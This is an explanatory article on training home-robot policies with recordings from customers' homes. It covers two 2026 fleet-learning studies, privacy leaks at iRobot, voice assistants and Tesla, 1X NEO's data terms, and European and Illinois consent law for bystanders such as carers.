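# Training robot policies on data from robots in people's homes: consent, poisoning and feedback loops

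## How data from deployed robots retrain the policy they share

Home robots do physical chores such as folding laundry or unloading a dishwasher. A learned model called a *policy* controls the robot by turning its sensor readings and people's instructions into movements. Robots of the same make can all run copies of one policy, which the maker can keep improving with recordings from robots in use. For example, if a robot drops a cup in one kitchen, it can send the recording to the maker, who retrains the policy and later sends the new version to all the robots.

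Companies that sell home robots want to retrain the robots' shared policy on data from customers' homes, but doing so carries risks. The robots record people who never agreed to it. A hostile household could supply examples that corrupt the shared policy. And a policy that learns from the results of its own behaviour can drift from what its makers intended. Few robots were doing chores in homes at the end of 2026, so most of the evidence comes from robot fleets in laboratories and from other products that send data back to their makers, such as robot vacuums and cars.

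### The parts of the loop

A *fleet* is all the robots that run the same policy and send data back to its maker. The data consist of *episodes*, each a recording of one attempt at a task. An episode contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, the actions it took and usually an *outcome label*, which marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Some episodes contain a *correction*, a stretch in which a person takes over from the policy or guides it. A *retraining round* is one cycle of collecting episodes, updating the policy and sending it back to the robots.

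The policy is now often a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs actions in short bursts. In the fleet described in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the VLA took images from three cameras and issued 30 joint commands at a time, enough for one second of movement, before processing new images.

Engineers have two broad ways of using episodes to improve a policy. The simpler is *imitation learning*, in which a person demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot's arms, and training makes the policy more likely to take the demonstrated action in that situation. When the policy acts alone, a small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator ever visited, where its next action is worse, and the errors accumulate. The standard remedy is to collect corrections. A person takes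 over when the policy goes wrong, and the recovery becomes a training example, but this requires someone skilled to watch the robot.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on outcomes instead of examples. Each episode receives a reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected reward, which in this case is the probability of success. Thousands of small movements may precede a single reward, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. Training therefore usually includes a second network that estimates the probability of success from any moment in the task. Movements that raise the estimate become more likely and movements that lower it become less likely, so failed episodes are useful too.

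### Home robots in late 2026

Robot makers want recordings from homes because homes vary so much, whereas a factory line presents the same parts in the same light. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes a flat where the cat is asleep on the keyboard, a sock has fallen under the sofa and somebody moved the cups to another cupboard last night. Simulators reproduce this variety poorly. People also ask for different things in different words, and Wang and colleagues point out that any single robot encounters only a small part of what the whole fleet encounters.

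The supply of such recordings is still small. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand do any work. Most of the others are used for entertainment. These figures are one founder's guess and cover factories and warehouses as well as homes.

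The best-known home model is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In July 2026 Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it in American homes at the end of the year, and on 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called it "upcoming". NEO will rely heavily on *remote operators*, employees who see through the robot's cameras and control it from elsewhere. According to Компьютерра, when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter spent a day with a NEO, an operator in a virtual reality headset did the chores. 1X has been open about this, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. Each operator session also provides a training example. A cheaper competitor, the $8,000 Isaac 1 from Weave Robotics, was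 on pre-order in July, according to Morgan (2026) in *Forget the LG CLOiD*.

Sunday, an American start-up, has the most detailed home results. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported on 4 December that Sunday's wheeled robot, Memo, had spent several weeks in 20 homes chosen from the waiting list of a test programme. It carried out 121 laundry-folding tasks on 1,860 garments, with no remote operator in control for 99.8% of the task time. That averages only about six tasks per home, and the 99.8% figure doesn't measure how well the laundry was folded. Sunday measured the results itself, as it did in earlier tests that humanoid.guide called "self-graded homework".

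It is unclear how much Memo's training depends on data from customers' homes. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), training starts with volunteers who do housework in sensor gloves shaped like the robot's hands, and continues with practice by robots on Sunday's own premises. Sunday credits this in-house loop for its progress and says that a little in-house data can produce improvements across homes the robot has never seen. If that claim holds up, a maker could do without much of what its customers' robots record. There seems to be commercial interest in the recordings either way. Bain Capital Ventures, a venture capital firm, writes in *Robots, Finally at Home* that once Memo is deployed, "every interaction becomes training data".

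### Learning While Deploying: 16 robots, eight tasks

Two research systems published in 2026 show the full loop in enough detail to follow. Wang and colleagues ran one, Learning While Deploying, on 16 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking grocery shelves, coolers and freezers. The other four were making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes into a box, and each typically took three to five minutes.

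The team started with 652.5 hours of older recordings. Just over half were successful human demonstrations. Another 128 hours came from earlier policies and included both successes and failures. In the remaining 188 hours, a person deliberately steered the robots into trouble so that the training would cover ways they can fail. The team first trained a pretrained VLA to imitate the demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning to all the recordings.

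That learning depends on a *critic*, a network that takes the camera images, the instruction and a proposed second of movement, and estimates how well the attempt will end. For each recorded movement, training pulls the critic's estimate towards a target:

y = r + γᴴ · Quantile_τ(V(s′))

Here r is the reward during that second, which is zero until the task succeeds, and s′ is the situation one second later. V(s′) is the distribution of the critic's scores for the actions that robots have taken in situations like s′. The factor γᴴ, slightly below 1, makes a distant success count slightly less than a near one. Unusually, the method uses a quantile of these scores instead of their average. An average would give little weight to a technique that works reliably but appears in few episodes, whereas using a high quantile amounts to assuming that the robot will go on to use one of the better techniques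 on record. Where the scores are widely spread, which indicates uncertainty, the method picks a lower quantile to avoid overly optimistic estimates. Training then shifts the policy towards movements with higher critic scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy that imitated the demonstrations.

The robots started with this policy, four on groceries and three on each long task. They acted on their own until an operator saw a need to step in, and the corrections were recorded along with everything else. Each finished episode went to a central store and became available for training after a median of 41 seconds. Every 50 training steps the central computer published a new policy, which took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. Four hours of operation produced about 60 robot-hours of new recordings.

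Training drew on old and new recordings in roughly equal parts. Even at the end, the old store was about eleven times the size of the new one, so an hour of new recording had about eleven times the influence of an hour of old. This weighting allowed the policy to change within an afternoon, and it also gives whoever supplies the newest data disproportionate influence on the policy.

The final policy averaged 0.95 over the eight tasks, against 0.76 for plain imitation of the demonstrations. This average combines an ordinary success rate on the grocery tasks with a graded score on the long tasks, where human evaluators scored each sub-step and gave half marks for a flawed success or a single retry. Reinforcement learning on previously stored data had already raised the average to 0.88 before the fleet collected any new data, so the live loop added 0.07 of the 0.19 gain. It added more on the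 long tasks, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.91. When the team replaced the spread of values with a single estimate, the same stage ended at only 0.78.

### Collective Experience Learning: successes to imitate, failures to steer

When a policy learns from human corrections, the number of skilled people who can watch the robots limits the size of the fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method, Collective Experience Learning, for improving a policy without collecting more corrections once it is reasonably good. The researchers tested it on five tabletop tasks with up to 96 AgiBot robots.

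The starting policies still relied heavily on human input. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and corrections gathered across the fleet raised it to 81.0%. After that, operators supplied no more actions. They labelled each episode a success or a failure, reset the scene and monitored safety.

Successful episodes go into a shared store, and the policy learns by imitating them. The software uses failed episodes only to choose which successes the policy practises most. Suppose a robot packing a phone box keeps catching the charger on the rim. The failure label does not show where the attempt went wrong, so the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the camera images and the robot's posture. It then compares the sequence with every successful episode in the store, including those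 from other robots, allowing for some difference in speed. The software picks the ten closest stretches, which probably show chargers going cleanly into boxes, and adds a second of recording on either side of each. The policy then gets extra practice on these clips.

Every short chunk of successful action, numbered i, carries a weight wᵢ. After each such search the weight changes:

new wᵢ = 0.88 · old wᵢ + (the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch)

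The probability that training picks the chunk is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Each time a kind of failure recurs, the matching successes gain weight and become more likely to be picked. Once that failure stops, their weights decay, and after ten searches without a match, a chunk keeps about 28% of its earlier weight. Training then makes the picked actions more likely, just as it does with human demonstrations, and the updated policy goes back to the robots.

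For the final tests the researchers used two robots that had contributed nothing to the training, with 60 trials on each for every task.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

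The robots also outperformed six human teleoperators using the same machines on the same tasks, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. A policy can evidently become better than the people who taught it without new actions from them.

In a version of phone packaging with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the failure-guided selection and had the policy imitate its own successes at random, it fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves that imitating successes improves a policy, but only for one sufficiently small update on episodes from the current policy, and the experiment made many updates on a store of older episodes. With only eight robots, even the full method left the policy worse than before on stool assembly and phone packaging, perhaps because so few robots had not produced successes to match all the ways of failing.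 Bigger fleets did better, which fits the makers' case for variety. But time per robot was constant, so bigger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Both teams compared their systems with RECAP, an earlier method from the American company Physical Intelligence. RECAP works in batches. Robots first collect attempts with the current policy. A value network trained on those attempts, on demonstrations and on human corrections then estimates whether each action made success more likely. Each action is tagged as an improvement or not, and human corrections are always tagged as improvements. The policy trains on all of this data and learns to produce actions like those tagged as improvements. RECAP averaged 0.85 in the tests by Wang and colleagues. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, it scored 75.0% on phone packaging, slightly below the policy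 it started from. Both scores come from rival teams testing their own adaptations of RECAP, so they are weak evidence of how well it performs when Physical Intelligence runs it.

### What a household would change

Both fleets "deployed" their robots in settings that researchers controlled, not in customers' homes. In the largest run of Collective Experience Learning, 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes in one working day. Staff labelled the outcomes and put the phones, chargers and boxes back for the next attempt. They also repaired the robots' hardware, which had a failure every 22 minutes on average across the fleet. A family will not provide this level of support, so its robot would have to get labels from the owner, a remote operator or software, all of which will make mistakes that a trained person standing beside the table would not.

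The volume of data is also a practical obstacle. A phone-packaging episode took up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. Each robot therefore needed an upload speed of more than 50 megabits per second while it was working, which the laboratory handled over a dedicated link. Many home connections could not sustain that rate. A maker would have to compress the recordings or choose which episodes to keep, and the rule for choosing would affect what the policy learns.

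The test on unfamiliar robots is also limited. Those two machines were the same model and did the same task as the training fleet, so the result shows that the policy copes with small differences between individual robots, but not that practice in one kitchen helps in another. Both studies also report on short periods, with four hours of live learning in one and a single profiled working day for the biggest fleet in the other. Wang and colleagues add that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution, which matters more in a home with a toddler than at a grocery shelf.

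Nobody in this work reports a before-and-after comparison for a policy retrained on recordings from paying households. Sunday's robot worked in 20 homes without extra training for each one, so those results measure how well a finished policy transferred to new homes. The claim that home data will improve home robots is, for now, only a reasonable extrapolation from laboratory fleets.

Moving the loop into homes creates problems at several points, starting with the recording. In a laboratory the people on camera are mostly staff, but a home robot's cameras record *bystanders* as well as its owner. Bystanders are people who did not buy the robot or accept its terms, such as children, guests, carers and cleaners, and their images can enter the training store with the rest of the episode.

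*Data poisoning* means feeding a learning system examples meant to change what it learns. It is possible wherever a household can influence an episode before training. Residents arrange the scene and give the instructions, and they may also guide the robot's arm or report whether a job went well. If the system imitates whatever is labeled a success, a false success label turns a bad action into an example for the whole fleet.

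Drift begins when the new policy goes back to the robots. Its behaviour then determines which situations the next episodes contain, which is called a *feedback loop*. If training keeps only the successes, the range of things the policy practises can shrink with every retraining round.

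## What home robots record, and which people see it

A home robot films people as a side effect of doing chores. Its camera has to see the plate the robot is picking up, so it also records anyone standing behind the plate. If the maker trains on the recording, employees or contractors may watch it before it is used to train the policy. People whose job was to review images or audio, rather than hackers, caused several of the best-known privacy failures in comparable products.

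### Why a moving robot records more

1X's product page for its humanoid robot, NEO, lists two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras that run at 90 frames a second, and four microphones that can focus on sound from one direction. The robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall, so it sees a room from roughly an adult's eye level. It connects through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. Because it has 5G, switching off the household's router may not disconnect it from 1X.

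A home robot carries its cameras wherever it does chores, so residents have a harder time learning where they can undress out of view than they do with a security camera that covers one room from one angle. Putting away laundry takes the robot into bedrooms and puts the inside of the wardrobe on camera. *NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes NEO opening the door to guests, which would put visitors on camera before they come in. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a phone or a virtual reality headset, so one member of a household can look in on the others.

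A smart speaker is supposed to record only after it hears a wake word such as "Alexa", but a robot has to film the whole chore for the episode to be useful for training. It therefore records a child who wanders in even when it is working as intended. The difference may be smaller for sound. Jang and colleagues write that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and listens only when appropriate. But the robot has to process some speech to tell whether it is being addressed, and they do not explain what happens to speech meant for somebody else.

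TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) cites Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer who used to head the internet bureau of the New York Attorney General's office. She says the data range from where people keep their dish soap to live video of the home and images of everyone in it, including children.

### From the robot to the training set

At full resolution and frame rate, NEO's two cameras would produce about 1.6 billion pixels a second. Software therefore has to compress the video and choose what to upload, which it can do without anyone watching the footage.

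When a remote operator controls the robot, that person watches the home live. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO's operator can both see and hear the home during a booked session. The operator can therefore see and hear moments that the company may never store.

The maker then selects episodes for training. In the laboratory fleets, failures and human corrections were especially informative, so a maker with limited bandwidth has good reason to prefer them to routine episodes. If a toddler grabs a shirt the robot is handling, the maker is therefore more likely to keep the episode. This is an inference from how the training works, since makers seldom publish their selection rules.

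Additional people usually label the recordings. They outline objects in images, mark where one step of a chore ends and the next begins, or judge whether the robot succeeded. Companies often buy this work from specialist firms that hire contractors in countries with lower wages. At 1X, the robots' operators do some of it. A job advert lists their duties as controlling robots in laboratories, and later in customers' homes, and helping to annotate the sessions, so the same employee could watch a family live and then review the recording.

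The maker's engineers may have access to a stored recording for years. McGee points out that outsiders can also get it through a subpoena, a search warrant or a break-in. The recording may also pass to a new owner. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the company's website, allows 1X to transfer customers' information in a merger, a sale or a bankruptcy. If the terms for NEO's recordings include a similar clause, a family's home videos could end up with a company it never dealt with. Customers of well-known makers face this risk too. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

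### The Roomba J7 leak

iRobot is also the company behind the clearest case of training images escaping from people's homes. In 2020, development versions of its Roomba J7, a vacuum with a front-facing camera, took pictures inside the homes of testers and employees. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires workers around the world to label data, so that the vacuum's software could learn to recognise household objects.

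In one project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in pictures of home interiors, and some of the pictures showed people's faces. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), workers shared images in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 screenshots, including images of a child and of a woman sitting on the toilet. Its interviews with labellers and researchers suggested that other images had probably leaked.

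iRobot replied that none of the images came from customers. The people in them were "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements. Colin Angle, then the chief executive, argued that showing such images to labellers was necessary to train the software. The company ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures.

Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 then came forward, and MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports their accounts. About half of them shared versions of the main test agreement, which ran to roughly 1,300 words. Testers had to accept that iRobot might use "text, video, images, or audio" for purposes including machine learning. The agreements they shared never stated that other people would look at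 the images. James Baussmann, an iRobot spokesperson, said that tests which collect images for labelling have their own specific terms, but iRobot had refused to show the magazine its agreements, citing legal reasons.

The testers had different complaints. One had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing images with third parties. Greg, an engineer who had tested more than 50 products, expected people to check the occasional difficult image but not to be involved on this scale. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly, and pointed to a prominent sticker on the vacuum warning that it was recording. But he objected to a storage system that let a contractor export the pictures.

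iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the vacuum worked. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, called this unrealistic for a machine that moves around a family home. He also objected that one tester had to give consent on behalf of everyone in the house, a problem that becomes bigger as robots see more.

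The leak involved test machines, so it does not show that iRobot exposed pictures from vacuums people had bought. But iRobot's defence depends on a distinction between testers and customers that a company cannot make if it trains on recordings from customers' homes. Roomba testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120, while a household that pays $20,000 for NEO can end up doing similar work.

### What 1X promises NEO's owners

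Most of what 1X has said publicly about NEO's recordings comes from interviews and an FAQ, not a contract. In the FAQ, which TechRadar quotes, 1X says it uses data from real-world tasks to build NEO's basic intelligence and make the robot more capable and safer. It says it does not sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners who do not want to help improve NEO "can always opt out".

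Børnich, the chief executive, was less accommodating when speaking to the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025. He said people buy NEO "because you're OK with that social contract", under which they supply the data. The *Jerusalem Post* reported that 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered to agree to let operators look into their home so the company could collect training data.

An opt-out is compatible with this social contract only if it is limited. Perhaps an owner can refuse to let recordings be used for training but must still accept an operator for difficult chores. The sentence in the FAQ doesn't specify this, whether an owner who refuses gets the same service, or what happens to recordings the company has already used. McGee warns that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data.

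1X offers firmer assurances about operators:

- **Approval.** An operator cannot take control unless the owner agrees, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). Owners book sessions in advance through an app.
- **A visible signal.** The rings around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is active.
- **Blurring.** The company can blur people so that the operator does not see them.
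- **No-go zones.** Owners can mark areas where the operator may not send the robot.
- **Who the operators are.** 1X describes them as its own employees "physically present in the USA", as Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’* notes.

These controls would have prevented some of what went wrong at iRobot, but each leaves a gap. Only the owner gives approval, so a cleaner or a visiting grandchild has no say. The coloured rings help only people who know what the colours mean. Blurring depends on software finding every person in every frame, and it doesn't hide voices or a hospital letter on the table. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of a bedroom, but its fisheye camera may still record the room from the hall through an open door.

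1X describes the blurring and the no-go zones as limits on what operators can see and do. For training, it matters more whether the stored recording is also blurred, because the policy learns from that copy and people may watch it later. Gizmodo reports that the video goes back to the company as training data even though owners can restrict the operator's view.

The company's legal documents from the launch do not fill these gaps. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to confirm that they have read the privacy policy and consent to it. That policy covers payment details, cookies and job applications, but does not mention the robot's cameras or microphones. Its section on children states that the website is not directed at them and that 1X does not knowingly collect their personal information, which would be hard to apply to a robot in a home with children.

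The most important terms may be in a separate document, the Terms of Sale, which 1X shows buyers when it invites them to complete the purchase. Someone who ordered in October 2025 therefore had to pay a $200 deposit before seeing the full terms, though buyers can still withdraw and recover the deposit within 14 days of that invitation.

It is hard to guess how many owners would refuse to share data. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their home, and 870 replied. The largest group, 409 people, had doubts about the data but still thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. Another 340 called the idea awful and "a total breach of privacy", and only 48 were happy to let the robot train in their home. Followers of a gadget site who choose to answer a poll are not a representative sample of future buyers, but the result suggests that the default setting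 will matter a lot, because many people who are unsure will probably leave it unchanged.

The first homes to supply data may belong to 1X's staff. 1X says in *NEO Factory* that it is expanding a programme that tests the robot in employees' homes before it is ready for the general public. An employee has a stronger reason than a customer to agree, and the robot also records the employee's family, whatever the employee's reason for agreeing.

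### How two other makers handle recordings

Sony's Aibo, a robot dog with a camera in its snout, raised these concerns on a smaller scale in 2019. It recognised family members' faces. Sony stored data on the robot and in its cloud, in a scrambled form that was not meant to identify anyone. But according to TechRadar, Sony could not sell Aibo in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric data.

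Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, is closer to the home-robot model because it has confirmed that it trains its AI on recordings from customers in its "product improvement program". Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that owners could volunteer for the program through the app, which did not tell them exactly what it would collect. They would have had to read the privacy policy to learn that the company could gather photos, videos and voice recordings for research, and could keep using recordings after the owner had deleted them in the app.

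Volunteers for the robotics company Sunday wear sensor gloves to record their housework. They know when they are recording, but the people they live with may not.

### What smart-speaker reviewers heard

Voice assistants have recorded people at home for longer than robots have, and millions of households contributed recordings without realising it. In April 2019, Day, Turner and Drozdiak reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* that thousands of employees and contractors around the world were transcribing and annotating clips from Echo speakers to help Alexa understand speech. Some reviewers handled as many as 1,000 clips in a shift, and they used an internal chat room to get help with unclear words and sometimes to share amusing recordings. Two workers in Romania heard what they believed was a sexual assault, and said Amazon told them it was not the company's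 job to interfere.

Google and Apple also had contractors listen to recordings from their voice assistants. In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant clips that a contractor had leaked. In 153 of them, nobody had given the wake command. Later that month Hern reported in the *Guardian* that contractors who graded Siri's answers regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Many of those recordings also began by accident, and even the sound of a zip could trigger Siri.

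Google answered that people reviewed only about 0.2% of clips, and Apple said they reviewed under 1% of daily Siri activations. With so many users, that is still a very large number of clips. Some were recorded by accident, from people who had not meant to speak to the assistant.

All three companies changed their practices within months. Apple suspended its programme, apologised, and brought it back only for users who opted in, with its own employees listening to the recordings. Google paused human review and later asked users to confirm whether they wanted to take part. Amazon kept human review as the default but let customers switch it off.

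Lawsuits took much longer. At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded private conversations after accidental activations and that Apple had disclosed them to others. Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing, so neither settlement established what they had done with the recordings. The US government's case over children's Alexa recordings was mainly about how long Amazon kept them.

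On 28 March 2025 Amazon also removed a privacy setting from some Echo models it had already sold in the United States. The setting turned speech into text on the device and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon told customers that its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud, and said very few people had used the setting. Customers could still have Amazon delete each recording after processing it, but they could no longer keep the audio from leaving the house. A robot maker could likewise remove an opt-out or a no-go zone, since these are also software settings. A household that has paid $20,000 for a robot would find it harder to give up the device than the owner of a cheap speaker would.

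### Tesla's employees and customers' cameras

1X stresses that its operators are employees, but Tesla's experience suggests that employing the people who see recordings is not much protection in itself. *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, Reuters, April 2023) reported that groups of employees had shared clips on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the sharing. The clips included footage of a naked man approaching a car, a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle, and the insides of people's garages.

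Tesla collected such recordings to train its driver-assistance software, and many of the former employees had helped label them. Tesla told customers in its privacy notice that camera recordings remained anonymous and were not linked to a person or vehicle. But seven former employees told Reuters that the software they used could show where a recording was made, which could reveal where the owner lived.

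Reuters could not obtain any of the images, so its report rests on testimony from several people. Some former employees said they had only seen people share clips for legitimate work. The case is probably the closest precedent for NEO, because paying customers owned the cameras, the maker wanted the video for training, and its own staff viewed it. However, a car's cameras mostly record the street and the driveway, while a home robot's record the inside of the home.

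### Training use or poor security?

To separate the causes, we can ask whether a failure would have happened if the maker had never trained on the recordings. Without training, nobody would have had a reason to send the Roomba pictures to Venezuela, the speaker companies would have needed far fewer people to listen to recordings, and Tesla's labellers would not have had the clips. Encryption and strong passwords do little to prevent failures caused by training, because the company has deliberately given the viewers access.

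Poor security can make this exposure worse. iRobot needed people to label its images, but those people did not need to be able to take screenshots and post them. Blurring faces before labelling, or keeping the images on computers that block copying, would have reduced the harm without ending the training. Accidental activations also have a separate cause, a faulty wake-word detector, but strangers heard the resulting recordings because they were used for training.

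Hackers can break into a home robot if its camera is badly protected and connected to the internet. In May 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers. In February 2026 Fortune ran a headline about a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. Either could have happened to a company that trained no models. But training gives a company a reason to keep recordings, and an intruder who gets into them can see months of a family's life instead of only what the camera shows at that moment.

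Remote operation would let people see inside the home even if security were perfect and no one used the recordings for training. NEO's operators look into the kitchen because the robot cannot yet do the chore by itself. If the policy improves, owners should need operators less often, and fewer people will watch live. But the robot will still film when it works alone, and as it does more chores, it will produce more recordings for its maker to keep.

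## Consent from people who did not buy the robot

Suppose a woman buys a robot for the house she shares with her 84-year-old father. On weekday mornings, a carer from an agency washes and dresses him while the robot makes the beds and puts away laundry. The daughter has accepted the maker's terms, but she usually leaves for work before the carer arrives, and the two have never discussed the robot. If the maker uses recordings from those mornings to train the policy for all its robots, the training data will include the carer's face, voice and work.

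The maker's legal position depends on where the house is. In Chicago, the carer's strongest protection is probably an Illinois law on scans of faces, hands and voices. The EU's general privacy law, which applies in Cologne, also covers ordinary video. Neither law lets the daughter consent on the carer's behalf.

### What the owner can agree to

The daughter makes a contract with the robot's maker when she accepts the terms. She can usually consent for her young children too. She can't consent for her father unless she has legal authority over his affairs, and she can't consent for a partner, a dinner guest or the carer.

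*Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 papers on bystanders. It distinguishes visitors, people who live in the home, and outsiders such as neighbours. Bystanders also differ in how easily they can refuse, since a dinner guest who dislikes the robot can go home, but a carer who leaves loses the shift.

Living with the owner isn't consent either. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes a husband in Taiwan who saw his wife with another man through the live camera of their robot vacuum, and recorded the feed. He used the recording to win about $16,000 from the pair. A court then sentenced him to five months in jail and fined him about $4,700, because neither of them had agreed to be filmed. Owning the camera was no defence, although spying is very different from training a policy.

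Someone who welcomes the robot's help may still not want to supply training data. To fetch the father's glasses, the robot has to process his words and its camera images for perhaps a minute. Training requires the maker to keep a copy, which its reviewers may watch, and most of the benefit goes to other households.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), which cover smart speakers, already treat carrying out a request and improving the product as separate purposes. In one example, a user has to repeat a command three times because the assistant misunderstands it. The customer's contract lets the provider process the speech to carry out the command, but it does not normally let the provider send the three recordings to human reviewers and add them to the training set, because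 the assistant already works out of the box.

A robot's failed attempt followed by a correction is a close parallel. A maker could reply that its robot still needs remote operators to work. That is a reasonable argument for letting operators watch live, but a weaker one for keeping the recording to train later versions.

The EDPB also wants a separate opt-in for each purpose, so that a user can accept one and refuse another. It is stricter about people without an account. Because the provider cannot attribute consent to them, it should process their data only to carry out their requests. If regulators applied the same rule to robots, the maker could process the carer's request to move the laundry basket in order to carry it out, but could not train on it. The guidelines are the regulators' reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

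### The household exemption in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers almost any automated handling of information about an identifiable person. It exempts what individuals do in the course of "a purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. If that exemption covered everything a home robot records, a carer it recorded would have no rights over those recordings under the GDPR.

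The main ruling on the limits of data protection law's household exemption is *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), from the EU's Court of Justice. Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, mounted a camera under his eaves after repeated attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and saved the footage to a hard disk, which overwrote old recordings when full. In October 2007 someone broke a window with a catapult, and the footage helped to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech privacy regulator whether the camera was lawful. The regulator found that Ryneš had recorded people in the street without informing them or getting their consent, and had not reported the system.

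The court held that a recorded image of an identifiable person is personal data and that judges must interpret the exemption narrowly. Since the camera covered part of a public space, its use was not a purely household activity. The ruling required Ryneš to justify the camera but did not ban it, and he could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family. The court was interpreting a 1995 directive, but the GDPR, which replaced it, contains the same exemption.

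In Cologne, the daughter is probably exempt if the robot stays indoors and its recordings are only for her. Her claim to the exemption is weaker if the robot opens the front door and films the street, and may also be weaker if she uses the recordings to check on the carer, because the house is the carer's workplace.

The maker cannot rely on the exemption for its own training. The court confined it to processing in the "personal or household setting of the person processing the data", which does not include a company's development of a commercial product. Under a recital in the GDPR's preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The EDPB takes the same approach to voice assistants, treating a company that uses recordings to improve its own speech recognition as the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to process the data and is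 legally responsible for it. So even if the daughter is exempt when she films her own living room, the maker needs its own justification once it takes a copy for training.

### Finding a legal basis for the carer

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of the legal bases the regulation lists. The robot's maker cannot use a contract as its basis for processing the carer's data, because the carer has no contract with the maker.

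Consent has to be specific, informed and freely given. The carer would need to know about the training before the recording started, and to be able to refuse without losing the job. German data protection law requires courts to consider an employee's dependence when they judge whether consent was freely given. For children under 16, the EDPB expects permission from a parent or guardian. If the carer brings her eight-year-old along, the carer has to give permission, not the robot's owner.

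The remaining possible legal basis is *legitimate interests*. The maker must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the carer's interests do not outweigh its own. The EDPB accepted in a December 2024 opinion that companies can in principle train AI models on this basis. A robot maker could easily show a lawful interest in a better policy. Necessity is harder to prove if practice on the company's own premises produces much of the improvement, as Sunday claims for its robot. Showing that the carer's interests do not outweigh the maker's is harder still, because a carer helping a man out of the shower would hardly expect the scene to be used for training. She would have a right to object, but she cannot use it if nobody tells her about the training.

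European guidance treats voice and video differently, so it does not point clearly to one legal basis for a robot with both microphones and cameras. The EDPB considers consent generally the most suitable basis for voice assistants, partly because a separate EU rule requires consent before a company reads data from a user's device for anything beyond the service the user asked for. For video, Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices*, a law firm's summary, notes that consent is a valid basis only in "rather exceptional cases". The daughter can probably consent to the maker reading data from her robot, but that still leaves the maker without a basis for using the carer's image.

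Whatever its legal basis for recording people, the maker has to inform them. The EDPB says providers of voice assistants must inform visitors and accidental users no later than the moment of processing, and concedes that this could be "especially difficult to fulfil in practice". A privacy policy that only the daughter sees in an app would not meet this requirement.

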